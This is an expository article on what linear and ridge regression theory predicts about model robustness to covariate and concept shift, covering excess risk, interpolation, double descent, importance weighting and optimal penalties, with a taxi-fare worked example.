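# What linear regression predicts about the robustness of learned models to distribution shift

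## Linear regression as a model of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data people later use it on. A shift can raise the model's error, sometimes steeply, and a model is robust to the shift if its error rises only a little. Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, is the simplest learner whose change in error can be computed exactly. Researchers therefore use it to explain, and sometimes to predict, what much larger models do when their data change.

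The usual theory of machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) points out that deployed systems mostly violate this assumption. A new camera angle, some blur or an unnoticed change in data collection can shift the distribution without any attack on the system, and the resulting fragility keeps deep learning out of some safety-critical uses. The damage can also depend on the model. Moving a handwritten character sideways typically hurts a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every pixel position, but barely affects a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights across the image. A shift that makes ambiguous examples rarer affects most models in much the same way, so a theory of robustness has to handle both kinds of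 shift.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Suppose a model estimates taxi fares from distance and waiting time, and is trained on trips from quiet nights. If the company then uses it at rush hour, cars spend more time waiting in traffic, but the rates stay the same. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs (covariates) changes but the relation between input and label does not. In concept shift, that relation changes while the inputs keep the same distribution, as would happen if the company raised its price per minute and customers went on making the same trips.

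To put this in symbols, let x be a vector of p inputs, measured from their training averages, and let the label be

y = βᵀx + ε.

Here β holds the true coefficients (the price per kilometre and per minute), and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. The training covariance Σ = E[xxᵀ] describes how much each input varies in training and how the inputs vary together. The corresponding test quantities are Σ₀ = E[x₀x₀ᵀ] and β₀. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) define covariate shift as a change in covariance (Σ₀ ≠ Σ) while the coefficients and noise stay the same. Under concept shift, which they call regression shift, Σ₀ = Σ but the coefficients or the noise variance change. Both shifts can occur at once.

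### The excess-risk identity

Someone now fits coefficients β̂ to n training samples and applies them to a test input x₀. Under covariate shift the true label is βᵀx₀ + ε₀, so the prediction misses by

β̂ᵀx₀ − y₀ = (β̂ − β)ᵀx₀ − ε₀.

Square this and average over the test distribution. The cross term vanishes, since ε₀ has mean zero and is independent of x₀. The noise contributes σ², an error that even a predictor with the true coefficients would make. What remains is the excess risk:

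excess risk = E[((β̂ − β)ᵀx₀)²] = (β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ₀ (β̂ − β).

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity for any test distribution with finite second moments. In the identity, the estimation error β̂ − β depends only on the training data and the fitting method. The shift enters only through Σ₀, which determines how heavily the error in each direction is weighted.

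A direction here means an eigenvector of a covariance matrix. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_p along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along its eigenvector. If Σ₀ has eigenvalues s_j and eigenvectors v_j, the excess risk is the sum over j of s_j (v_jᵀ(β̂ − β))². Even a large coefficient error adds nothing to the excess risk if it lies along a direction in which the test inputs don't vary. The eigenvectors of the training covariance include strong directions, along which the training data vary a lot, and weak directions, along which they hardly vary.

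Two test distributions with different shapes therefore give the same excess risk if they have the same Σ₀. This depends on the relation being linear. If the true fare is nonlinear in distance, the best straight line for short trips differs from the best one for long trips, so a pure covariate shift acts like a change in β for a linear model. This can happen even when a line fits the short trips well.

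### Least squares, and a two-input example

The training inputs are the rows of an n × p matrix X, and their labels form a vector y. Least squares picks the coefficients b that minimise the sum of squared training errors, ‖y − Xb‖². If there are more samples than features, and no feature is a linear combination of the others, the solution is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The error of such an estimate has two parts, bias and variance, defined over repeated draws of the label noise with the training inputs held fixed. The bias is the difference between the average fitted coefficients and the true ones, and the variance is the scatter of the fitted coefficients around their average. The expected excess risk is the squared bias plus the variance, both weighted by Σ₀. Least squares with n > p has no bias. Its coefficients have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, which is close to σ²Σ⁻¹/n for large n, so the scatter is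 largest in the directions where the training inputs vary least.

With n = 100 taxi trips, σ² = 1 and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), waiting time varies very little in training compared with distance. The variance of the fitted distance coefficient is about 1/(100 × 1) = 0.01. The variance of the waiting-time coefficient is about 1/(100 × 0.01) = 1, which is a hundred times larger.

On fresh trips from the training distribution, the excess risk is 1 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.02. The poor waiting-time coefficient does little harm because waiting times barely differ. On a fixed airport route in unpredictable traffic, with the averages unchanged and Σ₀ = diag(0.01, 1), the same fit has an excess risk of 0.01 × 0.01 + 1 × 1, or about 1.0, which is fifty times as high. The two input variances sum to 1.01 in both cases, but on the airport route most of that variance is in waiting time, whose coefficient the training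 data left uncertain.

These figures are leading-order approximations. For Gaussian inputs, Tripuraneni and colleagues give the exact expected excess risk of least squares as σ² tr(Σ₀Σ⁻¹)/(n − p − 1), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The exact values here are 0.021 and 1.03, so the approximations are very close.

Total squared error on real labels includes the unavoidable noise σ² = 1, so it only doubles under this shift, from about 1.02 to about 2.0. A shift can also lower the excess risk. If the test trips vary only in distance, with Σ₀ = diag(1.01, 0), the excess risk falls to about 0.01, half its in-distribution value.

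### Ridge regression

A common remedy for unstable coefficients is to shrink them. Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖², where λ > 0 sets how strongly large coefficients are penalised. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) shows that, along a direction in which the training sample has variance s, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s/(s + λ). This removes little of the coefficient when s is much larger than λ and most of it when s is much smaller. The coefficient's variance drops from σ²/(ns) to σ²s/(n(s + λ)²), but its average falls short of the true value by the fraction λ/(s + λ).

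In the taxi example, ridge regression with λ = 0.01 barely changes the distance coefficient but halves the waiting-time coefficient. This reduces the waiting-time coefficient's variance from 1 to 0.25 and introduces a squared bias of β₂²/4, where β₂ is the true price of waiting. On the airport route, the excess risk is therefore about 0.25 + β₂²/4, compared with 1.0 for least squares. Ridge has the lower excess risk only if β₂ is below about 1.7 in size. If β₂ = 3, its excess risk is about 2.5.

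On trips from the training distribution, the same choice of λ with β₂ = 3 raises the total squared error only from about 1.02 to 1.035 (for a distance coefficient of moderate size), so the mistake would be hard to detect in validation with a test set of ordinary size.

### More parameters than samples

Modern neural networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training samples. In linear regression this is the case p > n, or an aspect ratio φ = p/n above 1. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then fit the training data exactly, including the noise, so least squares has no unique solution. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit whose coefficient vector has the smallest Euclidean length, and it is the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero.

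Gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural-network training, arrives at the same solution if it starts from zero. The gradient of the squared error is −2Xᵀ(y − Xb), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each step adds such a sum to the coefficients, so they stay in the space that the training inputs span. Only one exact fit lies in that space. Any other exact fit equals this one plus a piece perpendicular to every training input, which makes the coefficient vector longer without changing any training prediction. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) state the result in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* for any step size up to one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX.

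A linear model can fit a single training sample exactly and still fail on a shifted input. If the sample is x = (1, 2) with y = 5, the weight vectors (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. Every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2), the shortest weight vector that fits. If the true weights are (3, 1), the trained model predicts 0 instead of 5 on the test input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input.

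More careful optimisation cannot remove this bias, because the data contain no information about that direction. Hastie and colleagues write the in-distribution squared bias as βᵀΠΣΠβ, where Π projects onto the directions orthogonal to every training input. Under covariate shift, Σ₀ replaces Σ, and the squared bias depends on how far the test inputs extend into those directions.

Overparameterisation also changes how test error depends on model size. In double descent, test error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again as more are added. The classical expectation is a U-shaped curve, in which test error falls as the model gains parameters and then rises as it overfits. Hastie demonstrates double descent with n = 100 samples of a nonlinear function of nine inputs, fitting sums of curved basis functions with up to 271 parameters. The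 test error of the minimum-norm fit rose to around 2,000 near 100 parameters and fell beyond that. A ridge fit with the best λ at each size had no such peak. Near 100 parameters, the fitted curve has to swing wildly between training points to pass through them all, which takes large coefficients. More parameters allow a smoother exact fit.

For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance (Σ = I), Hastie and colleagues derive the limiting excess risk as n and p grow together. Below φ = 1 it is σ²φ/(1 − φ), all of it variance. Above φ = 1 it is r²(1 − 1/φ) + σ²/(φ − 1), where r² is the squared length of β; the left-hand term is bias and the right-hand term variance. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1 the numbers are:

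| φ = p/n | squared bias | variance | excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Always predicting zero would give a risk of 5, so the heavily overparameterised fits in this setting are of little use. When β aligns with the leading eigenvectors of Σ, however, the risk can keep falling as φ grows, as it does in an example constructed by Hastie and colleagues.

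Whether the table shows double descent is open to dispute. Hastie and colleagues take their formula as a verification of it. Moniri (2023), in *Selected Topics in High-Dimensional Regression*, objects that plain linear regression has no separate control for overparameterisation, which seems right for this version of the problem. Raising p enlarges both the model and the task, because each new input adds a true coefficient to estimate. Moniri instead uses the random-feature model, a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, because its width can grow while the task stays the same. When p is comparable to n, the scarcity of samples also shrinks the fit, and theorists combine this effect with λ into a single effective regularisation.

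### Why researchers accept so simple a model

Linear regression is appealing partly because the alternatives are loose. The standard tool of learning theory, uniform convergence, bounds the gap between training and test error for every predictor in a model class at once. Large networks can fit even random labels, so their class includes terrible predictors, and a bound that covers those may be uninformative about the predictor that training finds. Bounds for shifted data have the same problem. The pioneering ones, by Ben-David and colleagues in 2007, add a term for the discrepancy between the two distributions. This term is never negative, so it can't reflect a helpful shift like the distance-only trips above. Tripuraneni and colleagues argue for giving up generality by specifying the distribution narrowly and computing the average error exactly.

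More broadly, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect solvable learning problems to play the part that the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom played in physics. Physicists learned a great deal from these two systems, which they could solve, before turning to systems they could not. Simon and colleagues also expect accurate average-case predictions to matter more than rigorous worst-case bounds.

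Refitting only the last layer of a trained network under squared error, with the other layers frozen, is also a linear regression. Its input is h(x), the vector of frozen internal features, and its output is wᵀh(x). To the extent that the label is linear in those features, the excess-risk identity holds with Σ₀ as the second-moment matrix of h(x) under the test distribution. Blur in a photograph, for example, then affects the excess risk by changing the features.

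Even a network that trains all its layers can come close to this. If its parameters θ stay near their starting values θ₀, its output is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f is taken with respect to the parameters. This is nonlinear in x but linear in θ, and training it with squared error is again linear regression, with the gradient as the feature vector. Very wide networks with a suitable scaling remain in this condition, the kernel regime, throughout training. Simon and colleagues also cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear in the same sense.

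Many of the exact formulas assume Gaussian features, but the features of a real network are not Gaussian. Hastie and colleagues therefore rely on the universality hypothesis that replacing the features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance leaves the limiting risk unchanged. They prove a case of this hypothesis for a random one-layer network, and do not expect it to hold for every network or data distribution.

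The serious objection is that networks learn their features, while the linear models use features fixed in advance. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolator behaves. Simon and colleagues report a known failure of this kind, in which linearised networks often overestimate how many samples a real network needs. The problem may be worse for robustness, because feature learning can change which directions are strong and which are weak, and the analysis above assumes these are fixed.

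Some experimental evidence supports the worry. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) reports experiments that varied the degree of feature learning in image classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, and on corrupted versions of them, improved as feature learning grew stronger. The experimenters also tested the features on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, by fitting a new linear readout. Accuracy there rose with moderate feature learning but dropped drastically when feature learning became very strong. Because the classes change, this test is harsher than covariate shift, and it does not refute any formula above. But it shows that strong feature learning can help on corrupted images and hurt on new classes, and a regression on fixed features has no quantity that corresponds to the strength of feature learning. Each prediction from a linear model therefore still needs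 to be checked in networks whose features change during training.

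## The classical case of many samples and few parameters

When samples far outnumber parameters and the true relation is linear, a single number measures the damage a covariate shift does to least squares. The fit has no bias, so the excess risk is all variance. For any fitted coefficients, (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ₀(β̂ − β) equals the trace of Σ₀(β̂ − β)(β̂ − β)ᵀ. Averaging over the label noise replaces the outer product with the covariance of the coefficients, which is close to σ²Σ⁻¹/n, and this leaves

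expected excess risk ≈ (σ²/n) · tr(Σ⁻¹Σ₀).

Without a shift, Σ⁻¹Σ₀ is the identity matrix, so its trace is p and the excess risk is the usual σ²p/n. If the two covariances differ but share their eigenvectors, with training variance s_j and test variance t_j along the j-th eigenvector, the trace is the sum of the ratios t_j/s_j. A direction therefore adds a lot of error when the test data vary much more along it than the training data did.

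In the taxi example, the trace is 0.01/1 + 1/0.01, or about 100, compared with 2 when nothing shifts. This is the fiftyfold rise computed earlier. The company would therefore need about 5,000 quiet-night trips to predict airport fares as accurately as it can predict quiet-night fares from 100 such trips.

A shift in the average of the inputs also raises the trace, because Σ₀ is computed from the test inputs' deviations from their training averages. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) works out the case of training inputs from N(0, I) and test inputs from N(α, τ²I), where the trace is ‖α‖² + τ²p. With p = 10 and τ = 1, moving the mean by a distance of 10 raises the trace from 10 to 110.

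The result also has a version for single test points. Li and Jiang (2026) recall in *Q-MMR* that the error of a least-squares prediction at x has a high-probability bound proportional to √(xᵀΣ̂⁻¹x/n), where Σ̂ is the covariance of the training sample. The expression under the root doesn't depend on labels, so a user can compute it for new inputs before trusting the predictions.

The multiplier tr(Σ⁻¹Σ₀)/p stays the same as n grows, but the excess risk goes to zero. A correct linear model with enough data is therefore robust to any covariate shift, provided the training inputs vary at least a little in every direction. This is because the true parameters minimise the expected loss at each x separately, so they also minimise it under every distribution of x (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*).

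### Importance weighting

That reason disappears when the model is wrong. Let y = x² exactly, and fit a straight line to training inputs from N(0, 1). The inputs are symmetric around zero, so the best slope is zero, and the best constant is the average of x², which is 1. The line y = 1 has a mean squared error of 2 in training. If the test inputs come from N(2, 1), its error is

E[(x² − 1)²] = E[x⁴] − 2E[x²] + 1 = 43 − 10 + 1 = 34.

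The best line for the test inputs is y = 4x − 3, with an error of 2. More training data would not help, since the least-squares fit would only converge to y = 1.

Importance weighting multiplies each training point's loss by

w(x) = test density at x / training density at x.

Averaging the weighted loss over the training distribution cancels the training density and leaves the average loss over the test distribution. Here the weight is w(x) = exp(2x − 2), so a training point at x = 2 counts about 55 times as much as one at x = 0. With enough training data, the weighted fit approaches the line with the lowest average loss on the test distribution, y = 4x − 3. That line has an error of 34 on the training distribution.

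The classic analysis is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). It covers maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable and is the same as least squares when the noise is Gaussian. As Ge and colleagues summarise the result, the unweighted fit is asymptotically the best of all weighted fits if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer, while the weighted fit converges to the best available one.

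When the true relationship is a line, the increase in excess risk from weighting is easy to compute. Suppose the two input distributions are the same as before, and y = a + bx plus noise of variance σ². The trace formula, with the constant counted as an input, gives the unweighted fit an excess risk of 6σ²/n. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) gives a corresponding large-sample formula for the weighted fit, which yields 6e⁴σ²/n, about 55 times as much. Most of the weighted fit's variance comes from training points around x = 4, but a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 only about once in 30,000 draws, so the large-sample formula is only a rough guide in samples of ordinary size.

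A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power γ between 0 and 1. In the y = x² example, the fit then estimates the best line for inputs from N(2γ, 1). Another measure of the precision lost to weighting is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted points that would average out noise as well as the weighted sample does.

| exponent γ | line the fit aims at | test error of that line | effective sample size |
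|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = 1 | 34 | n |
| 0.5 | y = 2x | 7 | n/2.7 |
| 1 | y = 4x − 3 | 2 | n/55 |

Importance weights raised to the power γ = 1/2 remove most of the error while adding only a small part of the variance that full weights add. Practitioners usually choose γ with an information criterion or weighted cross-validation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that using a single exponent ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is right.

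The weights must also be estimated. Lei and colleagues suggest pooling equal numbers of unlabelled training and test inputs and fitting a function α(x) that predicts which set an input came from. The weight is α(x)/(1 − α(x)). Recent theoretical work computes the weights on a summary of the input to reduce the variance. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives conditions under which this strictly lowers expected test risk in large samples, even for a misspecified model. The theorem assumes that the summary is given and the number of parameters is fixed.

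### Can any method beat least squares?

Shimodaira's optimality result covers only weighted fits in the limit of infinite data. Two later papers compare least squares with a wider range of methods using the minimax criterion, which ranks methods by their risk at the worst possible β.

Lei and colleagues assume that the true relationship is linear, the noise is Gaussian, the training inputs are fixed, and the length of β has a known bound r. They also assume the learner knows Σ₀ or can estimate it from unlabelled test inputs. When the training and test covariances share eigenvectors, the minimax method among those linear in the labels multiplies the least-squares coefficient along direction j by 1 − κ/√t_j, or by zero if that is negative. The constant κ depends on r, the noise and the training variances. They prove that this method's worst-case risk is within a factor of 1.25 of the best that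 any method, linear or not, can achieve. They prove the same factor when the test inputs vary in only one direction.

For the taxi company, suppose the coefficient vector has length at most 3. On the airport route κ comes out at 0.1, so the minimax fit shrinks the waiting-time coefficient by a tenth and drops the distance coefficient altogether. Its worst-case excess risk is 0.9, slightly below the 1.0 of least squares. The earlier ridge fit, with λ = 0.01, can reach about 2.5, because it shrinks the directions in which the *training* data vary little. (Principal component regression, which discards such directions entirely, runs the same risk.)

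Whether the minimax method beats ridge depends on the criterion. Lei and colleagues show that if β is random, with independent Gaussian entries of variance r², ridge with λ = σ²/(nr²) has the lowest average risk of all linear methods, whatever the test covariance. The criterion matters because a worst-case β can lie exactly in the directions that ridge shrinks most, which a random β mostly doesn't. Still, in their simulations with random β, 50 inputs and 2,000 training samples, the minimax method had lower error than ridge, and its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the training and test covariances.

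As r grows, κ goes to zero and the minimax method becomes least squares. Ge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a much larger class of models, including logistic regression. Their upper bound on the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is a constant times tr(I_S⁻¹I_T)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the training and test inputs, which measure how precisely the data determine the parameters. For linear regression with unit noise, they are Σ and Σ₀. A matching lower bound shows that every method, including those that use the test inputs, has an expected excess risk of at least tr(I_S⁻¹I_T)/(50n) for some true parameter near any given one.

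"All you need" in the title thus means optimal up to a constant, which is consistent with the 10% gain at the airport. The theorems require a correct model, invertible information matrices, a smooth loss with a single minimum, and a sample large enough for the loss's gradient and curvature to be close to their averages. In the Gaussian example with a large mean shift, the sufficient sample size grows as p³. Unlike these theorems, the paper's guarantee for *weighted* likelihood under a wrong model requires a bounded density ratio. The weight exp(2x − 2) is unbounded, so that guarantee would not cover the y = x² example. The paper proves that weighting is minimax optimal only for a specially constructed case.

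Ge and colleagues suggest that their setting describes modern practice fairly well, because large models are expressive enough to be approximately correct. But models usually become that expressive by gaining parameters, and once parameters outnumber samples, the sample information matrix is no longer invertible. They list removing the invertibility assumption as future work.

### Why weights lose their effect once a model fits every point

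The weights affect which line best fits y = x² because no line passes through all the points, so the fit has to trade error at some points against error at others. A model that can fit every point doesn't have this tradeoff.

Each gradient step on the weighted squared error is still a linear combination of the training inputs, with different coefficients, so the argument for unweighted training applies here too. Gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolator for any set of positive weights, as long as the training error goes to zero.

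If the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with labels 2 and 6, and the step size is 1, each step multiplies a point's residual by one minus its weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, five steps from zero give the coefficients (2.00, 2.46, 0). With the weights swapped, they give (0.82, 6.00, 0). After a hundred steps both runs are at (2.00, 6.00, 0), so the weights affected only the order in which the model learned the points.

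*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linearly independent inputs, even when the weights change during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. The result covers most versions of distributionally robust optimisation, which keeps raising the weight of the data the model currently handles worst. It also extends to very wide networks in the kernel regime, where the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions shrinks to zero as width grows.

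A ridge penalty makes the final fit depend on the weights again, but only if it is large enough to keep the model from fitting the training data closely. With λ = 0.1 in the example, the two sets of weights give coefficients of (1.8, 3.0, 0) and (1.0, 5.4, 0). With λ = 0.001, every coefficient in both fits is within 0.06 of the interpolator's. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version for wide networks, in which a training error below ε means that weighting can change a prediction by at most order √ε. They also trained a 784-input linear model on six images of handwritten digits. With no penalty or a small one, the weighted and unweighted fits converged to the same coefficients. With a large penalty, they converged to different coefficients, and the training loss stayed above zero.

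### Evidence from neural networks

The experiments came before most of this theory. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the share of test images labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear relation to it after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random start. The 82% is probably raised by the use of majority votes over nine runs, but it is hard to see a lasting effect of the weights in either figure.

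The pattern held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, and when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. These networks were not confined to the kernel regime, so the linear prediction seems to hold somewhat beyond its assumptions. In one exception that the linear argument doesn't predict, the importance weights still affected a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, after 1,000 passes. An L2 penalty (the network version of ridge) also restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not.

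Weights can still matter in a model that stops training early. BERT's predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle under the more extreme weights, and people usually fine-tune it for three or four. But the effect of the weights then depends on the stopping time, and Byrd and Lipton point out that nobody has a principled way to choose it. Zhai and colleagues grant that early stopping helps weighted methods on some easy tasks, but they cite two large comparisons on realistic shifts in which those methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training even with early stopping.

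Changing the loss can also preserve the effect of the weights, at least for classifiers. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain that this effect fades because of the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to prefer one solution among many that fit. With the usual logistic loss, a linear classifier that separates the classes approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. The loss on a point with a large margin m is close to e^(−m), so multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as reducing m by about 5.5. Margins grow without limit during training, so this fixed offset eventually becomes negligible. If the loss instead falls off as a power of m, a weight rescales the margin by a constant factor, and that effect lasts. Zhai and colleagues describe a loss of this kind, and another that divides the scores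 of different classes by different constants. Neither helps with squared-error regression, because an exact fit has zero loss at every point under any weights.

Most of this evidence concerns class weights, which correct for changes in how common each class is. There is little direct evidence on covariate shift, which is a different problem. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a small test in which weighting made little difference to accuracy under covariate shift, but the experimenters doubted that their dataset suited the question. In their synthetic experiments, the effect of the weights again faded, and an L2 penalty partly restored it.

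If weights cannot change the interpolator, then changing it requires different training points or starting parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed their networks' predictions, although down-weighting the same class did not. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding training data or starting from a pretrained model.

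## Ridge regression when parameters rival samples in number

The exact excess risk of least squares, σ² tr(Σ₀Σ⁻¹)/(n − p − 1), grows without limit as the number of inputs p approaches the number of samples n, and the formula no longer applies beyond that point. Patil and colleagues derive a formula for ridge regression that applies whether p is smaller or larger than n, with any workable penalty and any mixture of covariate and concept shift. It is exact in the limit where n and p grow together at a fixed ratio φ = p/n.

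The formula requires inputs that are linear mixtures of independent variables with bounded moments, and a training covariance with eigenvalues bounded away from zero and infinity. The inputs need not be Gaussian, and the true relation need not be linear. If it is nonlinear, β and β₀ are the coefficients of the best linear predictors in training and at test, and the part of the relation they don't capture counts as noise.

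### The exact error under any shift

The effective regularisation μ solves the equation

μ = λ + μ · tr[Σ(Σ + μI)⁻¹]/n.

The trace is the sum of s_j/(s_j + μ) over the eigenvalues s_j of Σ. Each term is ridge's usual shrinkage factor with μ in place of λ, and it gives the share of the true coefficient along direction j that the average fit retains. If λ = 0 and p > n, μ takes the value at which the shares sum to n. The n samples supply n coefficients' worth of information, which the fit spreads over p directions, with larger shares for directions with larger eigenvalues. If λ = 0 and p < n, μ is zero and every share is 1.

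The formula also needs a variance factor, which converts label noise in training into error at test:

ṽ = (tr[Σ₀Σ(Σ + μI)⁻²]/n) / (1 − tr[Σ²(Σ + μI)⁻²]/n).

If Σ and Σ₀ share eigenvectors, with test variance t_j along direction j, the numerator is the sum of t_j s_j/(s_j + μ)², divided by n. For a given test variance, a direction adds most when its training variance is close to μ. Ridge regression estimates coefficients accurately along directions with much more training variance than this, and shrinks them almost to zero along directions with much less. The denominator approaches zero when λ is small and φ is near 1, which produces the peak of double descent. With λ = 0 and p < n, ṽ equals tr(Σ₀Σ⁻¹)/(n − p). The least-squares result has n − p − 1 in place of n − p, a difference that becomes negligible as n grows.

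The expected squared error on test data is then the sum of four terms:

bias = μ² βᵀ(Σ + μI)⁻¹(Σ₀ + ṽΣ)(Σ + μI)⁻¹β

variance = σ²ṽ

shift term = 2μ βᵀ(Σ + μI)⁻¹Σ₀(β₀ − β)

irreducible error = (β₀ − β)ᵀΣ₀(β₀ − β) + σ₀²

The average fit misses part of the true coefficients, the vector μ(Σ + μI)⁻¹β, and this causes the bias in two ways. It makes predictions on test inputs wrong, which gives the Σ₀ part of the bias. It also leaves part of the training labels unexplained, and this residue acts like extra label noise. The factor ṽ determines how much both the residue and the real noise add to the test error.

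The irreducible error is the test error that a model with the exact training coefficients would still have. Under pure covariate shift, the shift term is zero and the irreducible error equals σ₀², the noise variance at test. The shift term matters when the rule relating inputs to outputs changes, which a later section covers.

### Where the signal lies

The simplest overparameterised case has uncorrelated training inputs of equal variance (Σ = I), twice as many inputs as samples (φ = 2) and no penalty. Every direction keeps the same share 1/(1 + μ), and the p shares must add up to n = p/2, so each share is a half and μ = 1. If t is the average test variance per direction, tr(Σ₀)/p, the formula gives ṽ = t, a variance of σ²t and

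bias = ¼(t|β|² + βᵀΣ₀β).

The geometry of the minimum-norm interpolator explains both parts. Without noise, this interpolator is the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs, a random subspace with half the dimensions of the full space. The part of β outside this subspace is the error, and it has squared length |β|²/2. Half of that comes from error along β, because the fit's component along β is only half as long as β. The other half is spread evenly over all other directions, so it is weighted by the average test variance t.

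With the average test variance fixed at t = 1, the bias depends on how much the test inputs vary along β. It is 0.5|β|² without a shift, 1.25|β|² if the test variance along β is 4, and about 0.31|β|² if that variance is 0.25. The noise contributes σ² in all three cases. Shifts with the same average test variance can therefore raise or lower the error, depending on how they align with the signal β.

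The effect can be larger when the training variances differ. Suppose half the inputs have variance 4 in training and half have variance 0.25, again with φ = 2 and no penalty. The shares are then 0.8 for the strong inputs and 0.2 for the weak ones, and μ is still 1. With |β|² = 1, the in-distribution bias is 0.5 whether the signal lies entirely in the strong inputs or entirely in the weak ones. Swapping the two variances in the test distribution lowers the bias to 0.35 for a signal in the originally strong inputs and raises it to 2.9 for one in the originally weak inputs. The noise contributes 2.125σ² before and after the swap, so the change in error comes entirely from the bias.

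### The best penalty for a signal with no preferred direction

Theorists often model the signal as random, with every direction equally likely. The best penalty is then λ = φ/SNR, where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is |β|²/σ². Patil and colleagues credit Dobriban and Wager (2018) with this result for unshifted data, and prove that it holds under any covariate shift, even when λ is allowed to be negative. The best penalty doesn't depend on the test covariance, although the error does.

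With |β|² = 1, σ² = 0.5, Σ = I and φ = 2, the ratio is 2 and the best penalty is λ = 1. The equation for μ becomes μ² − 2μ − 1 = 0, so μ = 1 + √2. At the best penalty, the excess risk simplifies to |β|²μ · tr[Σ₀(Σ + μI)⁻¹]/p, which is about 0.71t in this example. Without a penalty, the excess risk is 1.0t, no better than always predicting zero.

Lei and colleagues found this penalty best on average for a random Gaussian β. For such a β, ridge with this λ computes the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error in every direction at once, so the same λ remains best however the directions are weighted.

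Real signals usually do have preferred directions. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive a condition that shows how these matter. They hold the training inputs fixed and assume no shift. In the notation used here, with s_j the sample variance along direction j and β_j the true coefficient there, the best penalty satisfies

λ = (σ²/n) · Σ_j w_j / Σ_j w_j β_j², where w_j = s_j²/(s_j + λ)³.

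So λ is the noise variance divided by the product of n and a weighted average of the squared coefficients. If the test variances along the same directions are t_j, repeating the derivation changes only the weights, which become t_j s_j/(s_j + λ)³. When all the β_j² are equal, the weights cancel and λ = φ/SNR for any shift. When they are unequal, a shift towards directions with large coefficients lowers the best penalty.

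The taxi company's airport route is an example. Nearly all the weight falls on waiting time, so with β₂ = 3 the best penalty is about 1/(100 × 9), or 0.001. This penalty gives an excess risk of 0.9, compared with about 2.5 for the earlier choice of λ = 0.01.

Since λ appears on both sides of the condition, Timmermans and Alvarez solve it by repeated substitution, using estimates of β and the noise from a preliminary ridge fit. On synthetic data without a shift, the resulting λ gave nearly the best achievable error over a wide range of sample sizes and noise levels. It beat a sample-based version of the φ/SNR rule when the aspect ratio or the noise was high.

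### When the best penalty is negative

A negative penalty rewards large coefficients, so ridge's shrinkage factor s/(s + λ) exceeds 1. When p > n, the penalised training loss has no minimum for λ < 0, because increasing the coefficients in directions orthogonal to the data lowers the loss without limit. Patil and colleagues therefore define the fit by the closed form Xᵀ(XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹y/n, which sets the coefficients in those directions to zero and works as long as λ is above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n.

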